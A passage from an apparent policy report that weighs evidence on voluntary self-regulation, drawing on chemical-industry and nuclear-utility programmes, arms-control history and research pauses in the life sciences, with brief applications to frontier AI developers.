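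The record contains even less evidence about the risk of catastrophes. Suppose Covid-19 had a natural origin and no human-caused epidemic has killed 100,000 people in the last 35 years. The chance of going that long without one is 70% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99.8% if it is 0.005%. The absence of one is therefore only slight evidence for the lower risk over the higher one. Showing with the same 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic, and the technology will change in that time.

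If Covid-19 instead came from a laboratory, at least one such event has happened in 35 years. That suggests a yearly risk of around 3%, ten times the experts' baseline.

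## Statistical studies of industry programmes

Large human-caused epidemics are too rare to show whether a safeguard against them works. Pollution and factory accidents happen every year, so researchers can check whether companies in a voluntary programme pollute less or have fewer accidents than companies outside it. Much of this research concerns Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, because American chemical factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to it.

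### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices, from emergency planning to dealings with suppliers.

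The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required continuing cuts in waste without setting their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Members who fell behind might be embarrassed in front of other chief executives or offered help, but they were not fined.

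### Who joined

Free riders stay outside a voluntary programme but still benefit from the industry's better reputation and, as Nash points out, from the trade association's lobbying. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join for the badge, and moral hazard when members make less effort once they have it. To distinguish these problems, researchers look at which firms stay out, how much firms pollute when they join, and how fast they improve afterwards.

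King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Their estimates imply roughly these chances that a firm belonged to the programme in 1990:

| Type of firm | Chance of membership |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
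| Dirtier than expected for its size and branch | 5% |
| In a dirtier branch | 9% |
| Larger | 9% |

Each of the last three rows changes one characteristic by one standard deviation. A firm's size and branch mattered more than how it compared with its peers.

Many of the 1990 members had not chosen Responsible Care, since they already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of adverse selection. They too were dirtier than non-members, though the result is only borderline statistically significant. They may have joined to shield themselves from criticism or to get advice on cleaning up. King and Lenox add that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

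A comparison by Lenox and Nash (2003) suggests that adverse selection is avoidable. They examined four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a record of expelling members who broke the rules. The threat of expulsion is a plausible reason, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

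The firms that stayed out of Responsible Care were mostly small or made few chemicals. Large companies such as Dow and DuPont apparently tolerated free riders and laggards because they had the most to lose if the programme collapsed.

### Whether members polluted less

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the ten years that King and Lenox studied, but in their main comparison, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members. They found no significant effect when they looked at changes within the same firms over time, but this test was weak because few firms had joined or left.

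After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme also improved non-members, and comparing the two groups understates its benefit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for initial differences between members and non-members. In simple averages, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But members started out dirtier, and dirty factories usually have easier cuts to make.

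The researchers therefore looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but should not have directly affected pollution at a given factory. For example, local pressure on a Dow factory in New Jersey might have pushed the whole company towards joining without changing what its factory in Louisiana emitted. Using data on 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that the effect of membership on pollution per employee was between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. In their final analysis, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 factories, members' factories polluted 15.9% more than similar factories outside the programme.

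The two versions differ enough to make the size of the increase doubtful, but neither shows a meaningful reduction. The method also assumes that lessons learned at one factory do not help the company's other factories, although spreading such lessons was one of the programme's aims.

### Fewer accidents

The programme looks much better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 factories over the same years. They estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 factories, a reduction of 69.3%. In their slides, they describe reportable accidents as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital.

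This estimate is probably too high. Matching members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 factories, or around 15% if the starting rate was the same. The main method also gives a larger drop for accidents involving production processes or breaches of the codes (5.75 per 100 factories) than for all accidents, which is odd if the total includes them. Still, both methods show a reduction in accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

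One possible reason the same programme might prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory and makes the news, while routine emissions usually do neither. If so, voluntary programmes work better against dangers that members fear could harm them, such as a virus escaping in their own laboratory.

But a reduction large enough to make ordinary accidents tolerable may still be too small if each accident causes an epidemic. Even if membership prevents 69.3% of accidents, about 1.3 a year remain for every 100 factories, or 13 in an industry with 1,000 factories.

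### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox thought independent checks might finally make Responsible Care work, and the association was already moving towards them. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 the association required every member to get independent certification.

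*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after this change, using data from 821 factories between 1996 and 2010. It found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 factories over the same years.

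These results count against the idea that independent audits are enough by themselves. A likely explanation for the results is that the certificates concerned management systems, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste without requiring it to produce less waste. The results do not prove that certification was useless, because a modest benefit could be hard to detect, and certification had less left to improve if the programme had already reduced accidents.

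In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that successful programmes also have an outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies give little support to that claim, at least for emissions and accidents.

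### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The usual example of successful self-regulation is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any one plant could close them all.

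INPO sends teams, including experienced staff borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant. They examine how people run the plant as well as its paperwork. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the rating from the public but reveals it to the heads of the other utilities at a private meeting. A poor rating is embarrassing, and it also raises what the utility pays for cover from the industry's mutual insurer.

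Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of this pressure. INPO's inspectors criticised it for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the recovery plans were inadequate and that management had to change. The chairman and the president left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

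INPO found the problem early and helped force out the managers responsible, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But its private criticism had achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. INPO can also turn to the NRC for help. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, which is good evidence that American plants were running better. In Rees's interpretation, INPO deserves much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Nobody can compare members with non-members, because every utility joined at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say this problem is common in industries with few companies, which is one reason they studied the chemical industry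 instead.

King and Lenox also note that there were fewer nuclear utilities than chemical firms, and that regulation protected the utilities from much of the competition that chemical firms face. A utility that spent more on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless rival. Companies competing to sell AI systems have no such protection, which weakens the case for copying INPO for AI.

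### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines the role of the regulator. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency.

Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. The two findings are compatible because close inspection makes compliance harder to fake, while a company that joins under threat may care mostly about ending the threat. Both findings are statistical associations, and the explanation based on motives is harder to test.

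Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through. This is a serious weakness when one actor is enough to cause harm, because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to do so.

### Insurance as a source of discipline

Insurers may be able to provide some of the pressure that trade associations lack, by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. But insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He accepts that insurers sometimes fail, for example when they underprice risks to win customers.

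Trout thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company with $10 billion in assets might cause an accident costing $100 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of that accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to the company. An insurer liable for the full amount would have a much stronger reason to insist on the precaution.

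Trout applies this to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. He proposes that governments require them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. Trout doubts that a jointly owned insurer would appear without legislation, so his proposal is not purely voluntary. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article but may benefit if the idea is adopted.

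The nuclear arrangement is relevant to frontier developers in some ways. There are only a few of them, and a disaster caused by one would damage the reputation of all. A jointly owned insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and could learn from accidents at any of them.

Other parts of the comparison with reactors carry over less well. A reactor stays in one place, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without insurance. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, so the insurer's possible losses would also be smaller than the harm. Higher premiums do not deter someone who wants to cause harm and never buys a policy.

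### The worst performer

Nearly all the statistical studies estimate average effects, which can hide an increase in danger. If ten factories start with equal emissions, and nine halve theirs while the tenth doubles its own, the total falls by 35%. That means less pollution in a river they share. But if the risk is a catastrophic release from any one factory, the tenth may have become twice as dangerous.

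The studies also cover only companies that the government knows about. The emissions register that King and Lenox used leaves out factories that have fewer than ten full-time employees or handle only small amounts of the listed chemicals. A hidden laboratory like Aum Shinrikyo's would not report to such a register or join a trade association.

INPO could influence even its worst members because nobody can legally run a power reactor in the United States without a licence. The chemical industry's association had no similar power over firms that hadn't joined. It did ask members, through its codes, to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, which could extend the programme's influence to non-members. Lenox mentions a stronger version, in which members would charge non-members more for the chemicals they need. American antitrust law forbids this because companies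 could use the same power to drive out cheaper rivals.

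## Case histories from weapons and arms control

Physicists in 1939 had no regulator over them like the one that could close a badly run nuclear plant, and states still mostly answer to none. Four cases show how restraint fared without one. In each, it matters how many actors could have broken the voluntary rule, who did, whether the others could see it, and what replaced the rule.

### Fission research, 1939–40

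In January 1939 two German chemists reported that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. In early February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris, and raised the idea of keeping such results secret.

At least four groups looked for these neutrons in the following weeks: Joliot's, two at Columbia University in New York, and Joseph Rotblat's in Warsaw. The Columbia physicists sent their results to the *Physical Review* to establish how early they had obtained them, but asked the editor to delay publication. They also tried to win over Niels Bohr, whose reputation might have swayed others, but he doubted that a bomb was feasible.

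In March 1939, Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Physicists in America cabled Joliot to ask that further results be withheld. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons are released, and the Columbia physicists then let their own papers appear. Before the end of that month, physicists in Germany had told their government that a bomb might be possible. Nearly 100 papers on fission were in print within a year of its discovery.

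The physicists did later succeed in censoring themselves, though according to the historian Spencer Weart it took more than a year for the censorship to become fairly complete. In 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. If the committee thought a paper was dangerous, it asked the author to delay publication, and the journal recorded the submission date so that he kept credit for the discovery. This removed much of the competitive reason to publish. Only a few editors had to cooperate, rather than every physicist. The war also helped, since by then far fewer people needed persuading that a German bomb was a serious danger.

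The committee could no longer hide the possibility of a bomb, but secrecy may have hidden some of the later steps toward building one. Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that well-known Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

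According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat at first vowed to tell nobody about the extra neutrons. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues in Britain. They say this triggered the British bomb project, which probably gives him too much credit. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the decisive case in March 1940, when they calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium. Rotblat later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

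### The nuclear-test moratorium, 1958–61

By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the only countries with nuclear weapons, had all stopped testing them. No treaty bound them, and each had announced its own halt while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

France did not join the nuclear testing moratorium and tested its first bomb in Algeria in February 1960. It had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still held back for 18 months after the first French test, so one outsider did not immediately end the moratorium. France was far behind them, and its tests did little to change the American-Soviet balance.

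The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, with hardly any warning. It blamed the French tests and Western policy over Berlin. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, so the Soviet government was ending a pause rather than breaking a binding promise. But it carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and must have prepared them while the test-ban talks continued. The United States began testing again within two weeks.

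Other countries could easily detect nuclear test explosions, but not the preparations for them. Small underground tests were also hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 the two countries and Britain therefore signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside the country, but allowed underground tests to continue.

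France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still did a lot of good, because fallout adds up and the countries that had produced nearly all of it stopped testing in the atmosphere. It would have failed if a single test had been enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Biological weapons

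The United States gave up little when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, the country already had nuclear weapons, and further research might have shown poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

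Any country with good microbiologists could have cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, did. It expanded its weapons programme after signing, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly questioned this account but could not prove it false.

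Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came mostly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 17 years.

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a treaty creates a legal duty. But without checks on compliance it has the same weakness, because a party that wants to cheat has little to fear. Honest parties also get no credit for complying. Ken Alibek, a senior official at the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the US would give up biological weapons.

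Evidence of cheating may not be enough either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the American government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case partly supports this. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments first raised his evidence with the Soviet government in private. Their effort to end the Cold War may have been a good reason to do so, but the treaty also gave them few other options.

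The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system, and Rabitz points out that new work in synthetic biology has drawn fresh attention to this gap.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In the United States, law replaced voluntary secrecy about nuclear weapons soon after the Second World War. During the war, the press had voluntarily followed the censors' rules on atomic energy, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The article describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in late 1945 to figure out and publish how the atomic bomb worked. The War Department objected, but its legal position was unclear. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made it illegal to reveal a broad category of nuclear information, wherever it came from.

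This law was still in force in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite and that exposing that secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries.

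In March 1979 a judge ordered *The Progressive* not to publish an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. In September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

Bostrom and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by then, although Bostrom and colleagues say that only four governments were thought to know the secret. Thousands of people working for those five governments must have known at least part of it, and they had kept it out of print for over 25 years. The people who published it had never promised to keep it secret. Everyone could see the breach, but that didn't help because readers already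 had the information.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so the scarcity of bomb material remained an obstacle even after the design was public.

### Why few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, only nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and several other countries gave up their programmes before they had a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. In the preface to Harris's volume on dual-use technologies, Robert Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations.

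The scarcity of fissile material is the best explanation for why no terrorist group has a nuclear bomb, but it explains less about why some rich countries have none. Japan owns enough separated plutonium for thousands of bombs and has not built any, so something other than scarcity must be holding it back.

Inspections may be part of the answer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why governments accepted this. Nuclear plants are few and largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Soviet leaders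 that West Germany was not building a bomb, making an attack less likely.

Alliances also mattered. South Korea and Taiwan stopped work on nuclear weapons under pressure from the United States, which also helped protect them. Harris notes that deterrence has helped convince some countries that they do not need their own nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their own dominance. This makes the outcome look more like pressure from the strong than voluntary restraint. But the pressure did not always work. Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies.

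The norm against nuclear weapons, a shared belief that acquiring them is wrong, is the hardest influence to measure. Rosner observes that countries generally agree on the need to restrict nuclear weapons technology, but not biology or information technology. The belief may have restrained some governments, but it may also have spread because most governments had other reasons not to build a bomb.

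These factors cannot be compared cleanly, because many of the same countries had American protection, accepted inspections and shared the norm. The scarcity of material seems the most important factor, since the others depend on it. It limited the number of plants inspectors had to watch and gave allies time to apply pressure.

Agreements between countries that already have nuclear weapons are a separate matter. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified American–Soviet treaties kept the arms race from getting worse, though he also credits good luck. Several of these agreements were still in force when he wrote. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (January 2024) describes the collapse of the whole Cold War arms control system.

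### Restraint that leaves no record

Historians can study these cases because somebody published, tested, defected or went to court. A scientist who has a dangerous idea and tells nobody leaves no record to study. Historians know of Rotblat's silence only because he ended it and later talked about it. Weart pieced together the history of fission secrecy from private papers and interviews, but he notes that attempts to keep secrets are by nature hard to observe.

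The historical record can be badly distorted if failures of restraint are more likely to become known than successes. Suppose restraint held in 50 cases and failed in 50, but historians learn of 90% of the failures and only 10% of the successes. They would know of 45 failures and five successes, so restraint would seem to fail 90% of the time. Hidden violations can cause the opposite error. Without the Sverdlovsk accident and Soviet defectors, the Biological Weapons Convention might have seemed successful in the 1980s and long afterwards.

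Case histories can therefore show how restraint fails, but not how often. Comparing many cases chosen by a fixed rule gives a better estimate, although it still misses cases that nobody recorded.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less and remain just as safe relative to one another. They think the usual explanation, that each country fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a country could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Their model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating.

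Inspectors may also learn where the inspected country's air defences are weak or how to find its leader. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to use what it has learned and attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Some invented numbers show how the first condition works. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 20 to a country, that new weapons would be worth 100, and that a secret project costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 10 − 1 = 9. The country loses the 20 if the project succeeds, because the new weapons soon become known, or if inspectors notice the project before it succeeds. To deter cheating, inspectors must have at least a 39% chance of noticing an unfinished project. If the project's chance of success doubles to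 20%, they need a 94% chance of noticing it, so inspections have to be more intrusive when a country can arm faster.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft were easy to convert to military use, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

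Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s, although investigators later found that it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but this claim is harder to establish because some in Washington wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

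In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time. It later realised it could not accept such inspections itself. In 1987 the two sides agreed to eliminate their medium-range land-based missiles, after the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

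The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They are therefore important cases, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The evidence for that motive is strongest where officials wrote down their reasons, as the British did.

In the model, inspections need only be good enough to make cheating not worthwhile. That standard is reasonable for battleships, where one undetected violation changes little, but it would be risky for a pathogen that could kill millions, because a government that misjudged its chances might cheat anyway. The theory also applies only to parties that can make a deal, which excludes a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

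### Technologies that are hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect how hard such agreements are. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many other secrets the inspectors might see.

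They looked at 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, making 29 episodes in all:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements were comparatively easy to verify. | 16 episodes, such as warships and artillery. Many agreements, relying on spying or restricted inspections. |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. Some agreements, with close inspections or narrow limits. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

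They call the last group the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can properly verify compliance.

Space technology became harder to control as its civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not devise a way to prove that it wasn't. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

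The two studies give different reasons why the superpowers limited long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to do so in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads, so the two no longer looked alike. They cite a 1971 American intelligence report that explains the difference this way. Both changes happened in the same few years, so this case alone cannot separate their effects.

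Looking at every technology avoids the problem of picking dramatic cases, but it still requires judgement. Vaynman and Volpe had to decide how recognisable and widespread each technology was, and they knew which agreements had succeeded. Five episodes is also a small sample. However, they left out technologies such as microprocessors that would have made the pattern look stronger, because they judged that countries had little reason to limit them.

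For technologies in the dead zone, including artificial intelligence, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries restrict harmful actions instead of limiting what others possess. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. They admit that under such rules, countries could respond only after the damage was done.

### Acting early or late

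Rabitz's theory, that countries struggle to regulate a new technology and later find the early rules hard to change, rests on two illustrations.

Synthetic biology is the deliberate redesign of living things. Nobody can yet predict the effects of this new technology well, and a handful of industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Countries without much of an industry want access to the technology or protection from its risks. The United States has resisted international rules that would burden its large industry. The results so far are mostly non-binding guidelines and declarations.

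Nuclear power is a mature technology that now operates in 32 countries. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly agreed to notify and help one another after an accident, but they did not agree on strong measures to prevent accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 mainly turned existing voluntary standards into law, with weak provisions for checking compliance. If this pattern is common, a voluntary rule may do lasting harm by setting the content of the binding rule that follows.

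Rabitz compares what happened with what governments might have agreed to under better conditions, and nobody can observe the latter. Two illustrations are also too few to show how general the pattern is.

The 1963 test ban fits his theory only in part. He expects countries with the most advanced technology to resist limits on it. But the three countries that had tested most agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, while France and China, which had more to learn from such tests, refused. Cameron's explanation fits better. The leading powers could accept the ban because they lost little by it and it made catching up harder for others.

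## Case histories from research norms in the life sciences

A biologist who ignores a rule can usually lose their funding, unlike a government that breaks an arms-control promise, which has no higher authority to cut off its money. Most academic research depends on a funder, a university and a journal, and any of them can refuse to deal with someone who breaks the rules. In the five cases below, this dependence explains much of where restraint held and where it didn't.

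### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reports that after an early experiment of this kind, some scientists feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance would escape from the laboratory, while entrepreneurs saw a business opportunity.

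Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a risky experiment of his own after other scientists objected. In April 1974 he met a small group of colleagues, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold back. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach is known.

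The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their proposals. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding.

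Several things made the pause easy to keep:

- The technique was new, and probably no more than a few dozen laboratories could use it well.
- Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had made one of the first convenient carriers for foreign DNA. By his own account, he sent it only to scientists who agreed not to use it for certain risky experiments.
- Most of the American scientists relied on the same funder and expected it to set rules.
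- The pause was short and left plenty of other experiments to do.
- Anyone who made a dangerous microbe by accident would probably have been among the first people infected.

The known breaches came after the guidelines. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, admitted using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, but said they had destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with recombinant DNA that his university had not approved. He lost NIH grants and resigned as head of his division. The first breach came from competition and the second involved going abroad, and both problems recur in the later cases.

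The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within its limits.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, conclude from the history of the first recombinant DNA guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. A more critical article, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that the Asilomar meeting's lasting legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may win them public acquiescence. The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting was meant to prevent researchers from accidentally creating dangerous pathogens. Soviet scientists attended while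 their government was starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

Asilomar is good evidence that a small group of well-meaning scientists can stop when asked. It does little to show that stopping prevented a disaster, because later work suggested that the scientists had overestimated the danger, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines after almost 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. The policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

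### Bird-flu transmissibility, 2012–26

The H5N1 bird-flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic and what warning signs to look for. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work.

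In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details. The following month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended to a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers were in print by June 2012. The pause therefore stopped new experiments but did not keep the existing results secret.

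The signatories ran many of the leading groups in a small field, and none is known to have broken the pause. In January 2013 they declared it over for countries that had set terms for continuing the work. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer for the US government's rules.

The people who wanted to do the research had decided for themselves when to restart it. As with the unilateralist's curse, such a group is likely to lean towards action. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains that neither team had carried out a risk-benefit analysis before publishing.

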